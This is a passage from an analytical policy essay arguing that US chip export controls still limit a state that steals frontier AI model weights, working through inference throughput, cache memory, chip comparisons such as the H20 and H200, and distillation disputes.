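# Inference compute as a limit on the use of stolen AI models

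## The argument that stolen models still need chips

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is stored as a file of numbers. American companies spend heavily to produce these files, and a foreign state could try to steal one. Since 2022 the United States has also restricted sales of the specialised chips that run such models, mainly with China in mind. These restrictions could still limit a state that had stolen a model, because a model does work only while it runs on chips. Much of a leading model's value comes from running a great many copies of it, so a state short of chips could get only part of that value.

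### Weights, training and inference

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and the weights determine which token it is likely to produce next. Developers set the weights by training the model. In pre-training, they feed it vast amounts of text, compare its predictions with the words that came next, and repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights. In post-training, they adjust the weights further so that the model follows instructions and reasons through problems. Using the trained model is called inference. Each token it produces requires a new calculation with the weights, so inference takes computing power every time, whereas training is done roughly once per model.

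Training an AI model may take tens of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual type of AI chip), but it produces a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, described this contrast in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from late 2024.

Whoever holds that file can do much that an ordinary customer cannot. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, lists running the model without restrictions, modifying it for malicious purposes, and studying it to build a competitor. The model's owner cannot stop these uses by closing an account or refusing a request.

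The thief mainly lacks hardware, but may also lack know-how. In the ChinaTalk interview, the historian Chris Miller asked whether advances in AI are like recipes that anyone can copy or depend on experience that nobody writes down. Heim thought unwritten knowledge mattered greatly in chipmaking, where stolen blueprints are not enough, but perhaps less in AI because the field is so young. If he is right, a lack of chips is a more serious obstacle for a weight thief than a lack of engineers.

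### Theft and distillation

Public debate often confuses the theft of weights with distillation. A company that distils a model sends it large numbers of prompts, collects the answers, and uses them to train its own model. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), the lawyer Bahrad Sokhansanj objects to calling this model theft, because the distiller never gets inside the developer's systems and cannot see the original model's inner workings. Distillation can still be large-scale and dishonest. Sokhansanj cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese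 companies and says distillation gave them much shorter development times and lower training costs.

People disagree about how much distillation contributes. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of these companies' strategy. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China, yet DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, compared with 13 million for its rival MiniMax.

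A distiller uses the American company's chips to produce the answers, but needs its own chips to train its model and then run it. A weight thief skips the training and needs chips only to run the model. The distiller may need fewer chips for running, however, because distillation in its original form produces a smaller model than the one it imitates. The thief starts with a model of whatever size the developer chose to build, though it could use more chips to distil that model too. Below, "stolen" always means that someone has taken the weights.

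### What the chip controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, released the controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Related rules keep China from buying the machines that make such chips and from ordering chips of its own design from TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer.

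The limits on access to chips change over time. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its policy on sales of a somewhat older chip, Nvidia's H200, and began to consider them case by case under a cap on volume (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In November 2026 it tightened its rules on remote access by requiring overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their users, ABC News reported.

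These controls slow the growth of China's chip stock and lower its quality, but they don't take away chips that China already has or stop Chinese companies from making their own. An argument that relies on the controls can assume that a thief has fewer and worse chips, but not that the thief has none.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Theft removes the cost of training the model.
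2. Most of a leading model's value, whether economic, scientific or military, comes from running very many copies of it.
3. Each running copy occupies chips for as long as it works.
4. Export controls limit the chips that a state can devote to running copies.
5. Export controls therefore limit the value that the state gets from the theft.

A "running copy" here means one stream of output, such as one AI agent (a model working through a task over many steps) doing one job. A group of chips can serve many streams at once, but each stream takes up a share of the chips' capacity.

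*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, makes the fullest case that a thief would still have to pay most of the cost of a stolen model. Ord wrote it soon after OpenAI had shown that its model o1 gave better answers when it spent more computation on each one, and while unnamed laboratory employees were reporting disappointing gains from larger pre-training runs. He asked what would follow if AI improved mainly through more computation per use. If training computation stayed at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the computation spent on each use rose a hundredfold, stealing the weights would save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model. That cost was falling by a factor of about four a year, and the thief would face the same hundredfold increase in running costs as everyone else. Ord concluded that for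 a thief who wanted to use the model on anything like the scale at which leading models are used, running costs would make up most of the total and far exceed the training cost avoided. He lists a fall in the value of securing model weights among the effects of the shift.

That passage contains two claims, and only one depends on the assumption that training has levelled off. If training runs keep getting bigger, stealing a model saves more, and Ord's conclusion that security is becoming less valuable no longer follows. The thief has to pay to run the model either way, so premises 2 to 4 can hold without the plateau. But anyone who used Ord's essay to argue that laboratories may relax about their weights would be relying heavily on the plateau.

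Ord also points out that the vast number of chips needed to train a frontier model become free to run it on the day training ends. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that such a fleet could run "millions" of copies. If each task needs a hundred times the computation, the same fleet can take on one per cent as many tasks. A state that steals the model instead of training it has not had to assemble such a fleet, so it has to find the chips somewhere else.

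The argument is weaker if the developer uses the extra computation during training. Ord treats this as a separate case, with more ambiguous effects. A laboratory can let a model think at great length, then train a new model to reach the same conclusions quickly, and repeat. DeepMind trained its Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero this way. A slow search through possible moves improved on the network's first guesses, and further training brought those guesses closer to the results of the search. Someone who stole the weights of such a model would get the benefit of the long thinking without having to repeat it. How much computation a thief still needs therefore depends a good deal on whether the model's ability comes from its training or from the computation used on each question.

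The main source for premise 2 is Heim's RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which is about models that Chinese companies develop themselves, not stolen ones. Heim expected these models to match American ones that year and explained why this would matter less than people feared. He compared computing power to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one excellent flagship product, but it cannot make many, and each unit costs more. Similarly, a country with fewer chips can concentrate enough of them on one training run to produce a competitive model, but may then be unable to offer that model widely, try many other approaches, or support several leading companies at once.

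Heim then asked readers to think of AI systems as remote colleagues whom they never meet. A country with ten times the chips can deploy about ten times as many of these "AI employees" in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research itself. He put the American advantage at roughly tenfold, though the chart in the RAND commentary shows 77% for the United States and 12% for China, a ratio of about six.

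Heim argues that two countries with equally good models are not equally powerful if their computing capacity differs. The same arithmetic applies whether the weaker country trained its model or stole it. The proportion is only rough, because it assumes that both countries run their models equally efficiently and give the same share of their chips to running them. It also counts employees without measuring how much the last hundred thousand of them add.

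### When chips are the binding constraint

Premises 1 to 4 could all be true and the conclusion still be false, because a limit on chips does not restrict a state that has more chips than it can use. The conclusion follows only if chips are the binding constraint, meaning the only input that would currently raise output if the state had more of it.

Let *C* be the chips that a state can devote to running the model, *c* the chips that one running copy occupies, and *D* the number of copies for which the state has useful work, given its data, its electricity and the people available to set tasks and check results. The number of copies usefully at work is then

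min(*C*/*c*, *D*).

Chips limit the use of a stolen model when *C*/*c*, the number of copies a state can run, is smaller than *D*, the number it has work for. If a state has chips for 200,000 copies and work for a million, every extra chip adds output, and export controls reduce what the model is worth to it. If it has work for only 50,000, three quarters of its chips are idle, and tighter controls would have no effect until they had removed the idle chips.

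If chips are scarce enough to limit AI use, providers should be turning customers away, services should slow down at busy hours, chip rental prices should be high, and any new chips should go straight into use. If they are not, rental prices should be low and some chips should sit idle.

Observers have reported both patterns in China, at different times. In the late 2024 ChinaTalk interview, Miller mentioned reports that renting a GPU cost less in China than in the United States, which surprised him because China was supposedly short of chips. He also noted that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had not been raising their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as Google or Microsoft. He took this to mean that either China was not really short of chips or demand was lower than expected. Under the definition above, chips are not the limit in either case, since a state with little demand for copies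 is not held back by chips. Miller's possible reasons for the weak demand included companies' fear that a chatbot would say something politically sensitive, and caution left over from the government's crackdown on technology firms.

Newer evidence, however, suggests a shortage of chips. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that after the Chinese developer Zhipu AI released its GLM 4.7 model, demand overwhelmed its servers and it had to limit daily sign-ups for its coding product to 20 per cent of their earlier number. It also cites repeated periods of degraded service at DeepSeek. One would expect such problems in a shortage, and coding assistants use a lot of computation per customer. The two accounts could both be right if chips were plentiful when people used chatbots lightly but became scarce once they used agents heavily.

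Neither set of observations settles the matter for a stolen model. A single company may run out of chips, or of money to rent them, while others in the same country have some to spare. A government that had stolen a frontier model could take chips from commercial users, and the shortage would then appear in the services those users lost. A better test would be to see how rents respond to a change in supply. If China received a large batch of licensed chips and they were all in use within weeks without rents falling, a shortage of chips had been limiting use. A collapse in rents would mean that the country had already been close to having enough.

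### Theft as a shortcut around the controls

Heim has also argued the opposite. In the ChinaTalk interview, he called stealing weights a "shortcut" and said that those who obtain the file "reduce or even bypass the need for GPUs entirely". He also said that leakage from the laboratories "completely undermines American export controls". Someone who read only these remarks would think he considered chips irrelevant once the weights were stolen.

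The context suggests a narrower meaning. The sentence before the one about bypassing GPUs concerns the tens of thousands of them needed for training, which a thief does bypass. Later in the conversation, the host, Jordan Schneider, asked Heim what it means to be short of computing power. Heim answered largely in terms of use: a company might support one million users instead of ten million, and a competitor with ten times the computing power in effect has ten times as many AI agents working for it. The two claims can both be true because the shortcut remark is about obtaining a model and the "AI employees" argument is about using it, although "entirely" is accurate only for the training stage.

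Heim's remark about leakage covered more than weights. He had been describing how someone could learn the design of a laboratory's models by going to the right San Francisco parties. He called such design ideas "compute multipliers" because whoever has them gets more out of the same chips. Some help only with training. Others reduce the compute needed to run a model, so a thief who obtained one of those along with the weights would need fewer chips per copy (a lower *c* in the notation above) and could run more copies on the same fleet.

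Whether theft undermines the controls also depends on what one wants from them. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its November 2026 rule was meant to keep companies based in countries of concern from using American chips to *train* advanced models, in a passage quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). A stolen model defeats that purpose, because the state now has what the rule was supposed to keep it from making. The argument that stolen models still need chips defends the controls instead as a limit on how widely a state can use a model. That aim has some basis in the regulations. The January 2026 rule on the H200 requires facilities that receive the chips to guard against unauthorised use for inference as well as training. Heim also thought that the 2024 restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips,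 probably restricted running models more than training them, though he did not think the documents gave this as a motive.

Other critics doubt premise 4. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues against treating chips as a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their algorithms, enforcement has gaps, and the grey market is growing faster than the system meant to contain it. The evidence for the gaps is solid. According to the RAND commentary, TSMC made about three million chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon) for Huawei through a proxy company, compared with tens of thousands of chips in the highest estimates of smuggling. Heim drew a milder conclusion from the same failures, which was that the controls had been leaky and late but had still slowed China down substantially. A leak of that size does not show that the limit has gone, but it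 does mean that nobody can work out the limit from the text of the rules alone.

Chatham House would add further controls, including restrictions on which queries people may run on a model, at what scale, and who may access frontier systems through the cloud. These measures work while the owner hosts the model, but not against a state that runs stolen weights in its own data centres. In that case, chips are one of the few things an outside government can still restrict.

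In the ChinaTalk interview, Schneider doubted that any organisation could keep its secrets from China indefinitely. He suggested that if the United States and its allies could expect to keep a large lead in computing power, they might fund the kinds of AI research in which that advantage would last. Heim wanted the laboratories to improve their security anyway, starting with the measures that cost least.

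### A fictional case

The best-known depiction of a state with stolen weights but too few chips is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It follows an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. China holds about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and gathers its researchers and chips into a single national project. In February 2027 it steals the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. By August DeepCent is running the stolen model and training it further with nearly all of China's computing power, which is now 10 per cent of the world's. OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent. DeepCent's research moves at half OpenBrain's pace, which *AI 2027* attributes mainly to the shortage of computing power.

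These numbers come from a fictional scenario, so the episode illustrates the argument without adding evidence for it. Computing power also doesn't explain the whole gap. By August OpenBrain has moved on to a better model, Agent-3, so some of the gap must come from DeepCent having stolen an older model. The theft still helps DeepCent, which is two months behind OpenBrain with half the computing power.

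## The hardware needed to run one copy and many

The number of copies that a state can run depends on how many chips each copy occupies, the quantity *c* in the formula above, which varies widely. The first copy of a very large model can need two dozen chips, because the whole model has to be in memory before it can produce a word. The same chips can then serve many more copies, each needing little extra capacity. On a large, well-run system, each copy occupies about a fiftieth of a chip.

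### From weights to words

A large model does not fit in a single AI chip's own fast memory, so the operator splits the weights across several chips joined by fast links. One complete set of weights loaded this way is called a replica. The operator loads it once, and it stays in memory to serve one request after another.

A request begins with a prompt, which may be a short question or a hundred thousand tokens of computer code. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the chips can process its tokens in parallel, in a stage called prefill. For each token, the model calculates intermediate results needed whenever it refers back to that token, and the chips store these in the key-value cache. Without the cache, the chips would have to process the entire text again to generate each new token.

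Writing the answer, or decoding, is slower because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. For each token, the chips read the weights and the cache from memory, compute the token and add its results to the cache. They spend most of this time fetching data. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, says that chips typically use only about 10 per cent of their arithmetic capacity during decoding, against 30 to 50 per cent during training. Because prefill and decoding strain the hardware differently, large operators often run them on separate groups of chips.

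### Why the next copy is cheap

Once a chip has fetched the weights to produce a token for one user, it can apply them to other users' texts in the same pass. Engineers call this batching. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model on a single chip handling short texts. The time to produce one token for every user in the batch is the larger of two quantities:

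- bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth
- 2 × parameters × users in the batch ÷ arithmetic operations per second

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read each second. The upper line is therefore the time needed to read the weights. The lower line is the time needed for the arithmetic, and only this time grows with the number of users.

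Nvidia's H100 chip can read roughly 3.4 trillion bytes and perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second. Reading the weights of a small model, with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes 4.7 milliseconds. The arithmetic to generate one token for one user takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the chip could serve nearly 300 users at once before the arithmetic took as long as the reading. Each of them would get about 210 tokens a second, the same as a lone user, so the chip time per token would fall nearly 300-fold. Beyond that point, extra users slow everybody down without reducing the chip time per token.

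Real systems fall short of this because each user needs a separate cache. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that the total cache grows in proportion to the number of simultaneous users. It also grows with the length of each text. An operator has to stop adding copies to a replica when the caches fill the memory or each copy becomes too slow to be useful.

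### Two formulas and a worked example

The memory limit gives the smallest number of chips that can hold a replica:

chips per replica ≥ (parameters × bytes per parameter + cache) ÷ memory per chip

The speed limit gives the number of copies that a fleet can run:

running copies = (chips × tokens per second per chip) ÷ tokens per second per copy

In the second formula, "tokens" means tokens the model writes. If 24 chips each produce 1,000 tokens a second and each copy needs 20 tokens a second, the chips can run 1,200 copies, and *c* is 0.02, but only if their memory can also hold 1,200 caches.

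A realistic model size is roughly 3 trillion parameters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) planned that size for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A stolen American model could well be about as large. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

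At one byte per parameter, 3 trillion parameters fill 3,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 22 chips. Operators usually buy these chips in servers of eight, so they would need three servers, or 24 chips. Together these hold 3,384 gigabytes, leaving 384 for the caches and working space.

At half a byte per parameter, the weights shrink to 1,500 gigabytes and need 11 chips. That still means two servers, but now with 756 gigabytes to spare. The minimum also depends heavily on the chip:

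| Memory per chip | One byte per parameter | Half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 96 GB (Nvidia H20) | 32 chips, four servers | 16 chips, two servers |
| 141 GB (Nvidia H200) | 22 chips, three servers | 11 chips, two servers |
| 288 GB (Nvidia B300) | 11 chips, two servers | 6 chips, one server |

Storing each parameter in fewer bytes makes it less precise, which can make the model worse. One byte per parameter seems to be safe. Zuo and colleagues ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at that precision and found that its accuracy on 16 benchmarks was comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service. Half a byte is riskier unless the developer has prepared the model for it, as Moonshot AI did by training Kimi K3 to work with four-bit weights, according to the model description in *Kimi K3*. A thief could still compress a model trained only at higher precision, but the model might lose some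 of its ability.

The formula can be checked against Kimi K3, whose published weights take up about 1,560 gigabytes. By the formula, they would fit on six chips of 288 gigabytes. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a popular open-source program for running models, calls for at least eight such chips, and for several servers under heavy use. Quilici and colleagues report that the model does not fit on a server of eight B200s, which have 192 gigabytes each, or 1,536 in all. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, according to the cloud company Northflank (2026). The formula gives the smallest replica that works, but the economical size can be several times larger.

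Models of similar ability can differ in size. According to The Business Times, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, in November 2026 and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fit on a single server of H200s.

### Measured throughput

The best public record of a large service in operation comes from DeepSeek, which described the system behind its V3 and R1 models in early 2025. The service ran on servers with eight H800s each, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. According to DeepSeek's figures, relayed in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, an average server processed 73,700 tokens a second if it was reading prompts, or produced 14,800 if it was writing answers. The latter is 1,850 tokens a second per chip. Users received 20 to 22 tokens a second, according to Analytics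 Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Dividing 1,850 by that speed gives 84 to 92 running copies per chip.

That count leaves out the chips that were reading prompts. Over 24 hours the service read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, using about 227 servers on average. Averaged over all of those servers, each chip wrote about 1,070 tokens per second, enough for roughly 50 copies. Prompt reading explains the difference, since at the rates above, reading that many tokens in a day takes about 95 servers and writing takes about 131, which accounts for nearly all of the 227 in use. Reading would have taken more hardware if 56 per cent of the incoming tokens had not already been cached.

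Idle time further lowers the number of copies per chip. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 278 servers at the busiest hours and moved some of them to research and training at night. If it had kept all 278 on the service around the clock, it would have averaged about 42 copies per chip. A government running agents on long projects could avoid much of this loss, because agents can work through the night.

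Other teams have measured similar rates with the same family of models. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 written tokens a second per server of eight H100s, or about 2,800 per chip, with short prompts of 2,000 tokens. vLLM later reported 2,200 per chip on H200s in conditions close to those of a commercial service. Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 per chip on Huawei's Ascend 910. Most of them work for Huawei, but their result is close to DeepSeek's on Nvidia hardware, and it means that a Chinese-made chip can serve a model of this size at a useful rate.

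### Faster copies

These rates apply to copies that write about 20 tokens a second. An operator who wants each copy to work faster has to put fewer of them in a batch. When Zuo and colleagues allowed up to 50 milliseconds per token, each chip could support up to 97 copies. When they cut the limit to 15 milliseconds, each copy ran a little over three times as fast, but output per chip fell to 538 tokens a second, enough for about eight copies.

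SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a configuration in which raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. The chip then served about 300 times fewer users. Erdil's theory predicts a much smaller loss than these measurements. In a simplified version that assumes unlimited network capacity, running a large model at its highest possible speed takes only about three times as much chip time per token as running it at its most efficient speed. Because the loss can be so large in practice, an estimate of how many copies a chip can run is of little use without the speed of each copy.

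### Long agent sessions

An agent working on a large program accumulates a long record of files, commands and results, and its cache grows with that record. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built a test, AA-AgentPerf, that replays recorded coding sessions to measure how many agents a system can serve at a set speed. The average request contains about 27,000 tokens of input and the longest about 131,000, according to *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. The test also includes pauses, typically of about a second, while the agent waits for a tool to finish. The chips do no computation for the agent during a pause, but the system still has to keep the agent's cache.

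NVIDIA published results for running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at 30 tokens a second per agent. Each of NVIDIA's recent GB300 chips served 57.5 agents, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. The January 2026 rule covers sales of the H200 to China.

That forty-fold gap probably overstates the H200's disadvantage. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's engineers tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis' own staff set up the H200s and may have left more performance unused.

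Quilici and colleagues tested the same model with recordings of their firm's work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Half of the requests contained more than 88,000 tokens. They ran 384 agents at once on a server of eight B300s (48 per chip) and 196 on a server of eight B200s (about 25 per chip). They did not hold the speed per agent fixed, so these figures are not directly comparable with NVIDIA's.

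The B300 has only 50% more memory than the B200, but its server kept about twice as much cache in fast memory, 43 million tokens compared with 22 million. This is because the weights would take up the same space on either server, about 800 gigabytes if stored at half a byte per parameter. That leaves roughly 1,500 of the B300 server's 2,304 gigabytes for cache, but only about 740 of the B200 server's 1,536. In both cases, the cache works out to about 112,000 tokens and just under 4 gigabytes per agent.

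Suppose that each agent running the 3-trillion-parameter model also needed 4 gigabytes of cache. Three servers of H200s would have 384 gigabytes left over, enough for 96 agents, or four per chip. A fourth server would add 1,128 gigabytes, all of it available for cache, and raise the total to 378 agents, or nearly 12 per chip. Halving the bytes per parameter instead would make room for 471 agents on the original three servers, or nearly 20 per chip.

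Those are upper limits set by memory, and the real numbers could be much lower. In NVIDIA's results, the H200s ran only 1.4 agents each with a model about half the size. The cache per agent also depends on the model's design. According to Somala, a DeepSeek technique shrinks it by more than 90 per cent.

Operators can move part of the cache to a server's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower. However, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found that on H200s, relying on ordinary memory caused unreasonable delays as the number of users grew.

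The second formula works only with tokens the model writes, but some published throughput tests for agents count every token that passes through the system, including input read from the cache. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives 7,855 tokens a second per chip at 30 tokens a second per user. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 260, which overstates the number of copies a chip can run, because an agent submits its whole history again at every step and most of the 7,855 are old tokens. In SemiAnalysis' recordings, a perfect cache could supply about 99 per cent of a typical request.

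### Models made of experts

The DeepSeek and Kimi models are mixtures of experts, which means they contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. According to Moonshot, Kimi K3 has 896 experts and sends each token through 16, so it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token. Each token therefore requires only as much arithmetic as it would in a model less than a twentieth of the size. All the experts must still be held in memory, because the next token may need different ones. The design therefore makes later copies cheaper to run but does not reduce the size of the first replica.

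Dividing a model into many experts also makes batching harder. If 300 users share a replica of Kimi K3, each expert receives an average of about five tokens at a time (300 × 16 ÷ 896), so the chips fetch an expert's weights to process very few tokens. Giving every expert 300 tokens at once would take almost 17,000 users.

Large operators deal with this by spreading the experts over many chips and pooling their users. According to DeepSeek AI Insights, DeepSeek said that this makes batches larger and leaves each chip with fewer experts to read from memory. Zuo and colleagues spread DeepSeek-R1 over 320 dies, with one expert on each. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), a study by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, likewise finds that output per server rises as more servers join the group.

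An actor with 24 chips could run the 3-trillion-parameter model but would run fewer copies per chip than an actor with thousands of chips. Heim's rule that ten times the chips can run ten times the copies is a fair approximation when comparing two large fleets, but it understates the advantage of a large fleet over a very small one.

### Software for older chips

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* shows the largest gap between chip generations. At about 107 tokens a second per user, a GB300 handled 11,814 input and output tokens a second, while an H200 handled 70. This doesn't necessarily mean that older chips are useless for the largest models.

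SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes the model's poor performance on the H200's generation of chips more to software than to hardware. The model's size is part of the problem, but nobody had yet written the tuned programs it needs on those chips. DeepSeek-R1 ran well on the same generation for years because engineers had worked on it steadily.

A stolen model with an unfamiliar design would raise the same problem, unless the thief also took the developer's software for running it. A determined state could assign engineers to write its own. The LMSYS result suggests that this can be quick when the design is public. About two months after DeepSeek described its system, an open-source version nearly matched the published speeds. A secret design would probably take longer, and until the software was finished, the thief would run far fewer copies on each chip than the hardware allows.

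### The training cluster as a fleet

While a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips work together on a single set of weights. When training ends, the developer can load many copies of the finished weights onto the same chips. A cluster of 48,000 H200s, for example, could hold 2,000 copies of the 3-trillion-parameter model at 24 chips each.

Suppose a cluster trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, or about 3.5 million tokens a second. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, because the chips must also work out how to adjust the weights. At the same efficiency, the cluster could therefore process about 10 million tokens a second when running the model. If the chips are only a quarter as efficient when generating text, as Somala's figures suggest, the rate falls to about 2.6 million tokens a second, enough for 130,000 copies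 at 20 tokens a second each. A cluster ten times as large, which could finish the same training run in 10 days, could run 1.3 million copies.

Dario Amodei's estimate of "millions" of copies, which Ord reports without a calculation, is plausible on these figures if the cluster is big enough. At DeepSeek's average of about 50 copies per chip, 20,000 chips would run a million copies of a model like R1, and 50,000 would run 2.5 million. For coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA's results imply about 2.9 million copies on 50,000 GB300s but only 70,000 on the same number of H200s.

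Ord adds that Amodei expected each copy to work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, so the copies could do more work than the same number of people. The hundredfold rise in computation per task that Ord considers could slow each copy instead of reducing the number of copies, and the loss of work per day would be the same.

A thief who has to assemble a fleet of chips from scratch can spread them across many places more easily than a developer who is training a model, because replicas do not need to exchange data with one another. Somala argues that this suits China, where some supposed clusters of 10,000 chips are really scattered groups that would be poor for training. The chips within each replica still need fast links, however. A single server of eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to hold the 3-trillion-parameter model even at half a byte per parameter.

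## Memory bandwidth and the controls on high-bandwidth memory

The speed at which a model generates text depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory, whereas the speed of training and prompt processing usually depends on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. A chip can therefore be poor for training but good for running models, and the first American export controls took little account of this. Since December 2024 the controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI chip's processor. By late 2026 a shortage of HBM was the main limit on China's output of AI chips.

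### Arithmetic intensity

Whether memory or arithmetic sets the pace depends on two ratios:

- a task's arithmetic intensity = operations performed ÷ bytes read from memory
- a chip's ratio = operations per second ÷ bytes read per second

If the task's intensity is lower than the chip's ratio, the chip finishes its arithmetic before the next data arrive, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. If the intensity is higher, the limit is how fast the chip can do arithmetic. For Nvidia's H100 working with 16-bit numbers, the ratio is about 290 operations per byte.

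To produce a token, the chip performs two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so serving one user has an intensity of 1 operation per byte and uses about a third of one per cent of the H100's arithmetic capacity. If the chip serves 32 users each time it reads the weights, the intensity rises to 32 and the chip uses 11 per cent. At about 290 users, the intensity equals the chip's ratio of arithmetic capacity to memory bandwidth, which gives the same limit on batching as Erdil's formula.

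Processing a single prompt of 10,000 tokens has an intensity of 10,000, because the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every token. Training batches often contain millions of tokens. Prompt processing and training both have intensities far above the H100's ratio.

When texts are long, writing can stay below that ratio however many users there are, because users share the weights but not their caches. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example has 16 gigabytes of weights. Suppose each user's cache fills one gigabyte. With 32 users, the chip reads 48 gigabytes to perform 512 billion operations, an intensity of about 11, compared with 32 without the caches. Adding users could not raise it above 16, leaving aside the small amount of arithmetic on the cache itself. The H100's memory would be full at 64 users, when the intensity is about 13 and more than 95 per cent of the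 chip's arithmetic capacity is idle.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to comply with limits that the United States had tightened in October 2023. Those limits applied to arithmetic speed, in total and per unit of chip area. The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H20 scores 2,368, just under a threshold of 2,400. The limits did not require Nvidia to reduce the chip's memory.

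| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Operations per byte | about 290 | 37 |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but more memory and faster access to it. With one user, it would read the 8-billion-parameter model's weights in 4 milliseconds and generate 250 tokens a second, against about 210 for the H100. This advantage is close to the 20 per cent that Somala reports for the H20.

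The H20 keeps its advantage in large batches if the texts are long. With a one-gigabyte cache per user, the H20 has room for 80 users and could generate about 3,300 tokens a second in total. The H100 has room for 64 and could generate about 2,700. But with short texts and very large batches, arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and the H100 could generate almost seven times as many tokens a second as the H20.

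The H20 is also slow at reading prompts. A 10,000-token prompt would take it at least 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds for the H100. DeepSeek's service needed about 95 H800 servers to read prompts. With H20s, whose arithmetic is 6.7 times slower, it would have needed more than 600 servers, well over twice the number in the whole service. So although the H20 was a strong chip for writing text, DeepSeek could not have replaced its whole fleet with the same number of H20s.

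In 2025, when the controls still allowed sales of the H20, Somala called for a ban on it. He cited an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Nvidia had made more than a million of the chips in 2024, most of them probably for China. He also argued that a delay would do more harm with chips for running models than with chips for training, because chips for running models stay useful for longer.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would grant the licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales.

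The January 2026 policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on chips like the H200 allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (BIS, 2026). The H20 is well within both limits. The government was prepared to consider chips with much higher bandwidth nine months after it had first required a licence for a chip with 4,000 gigabytes a second.

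### What the HBM rule covers

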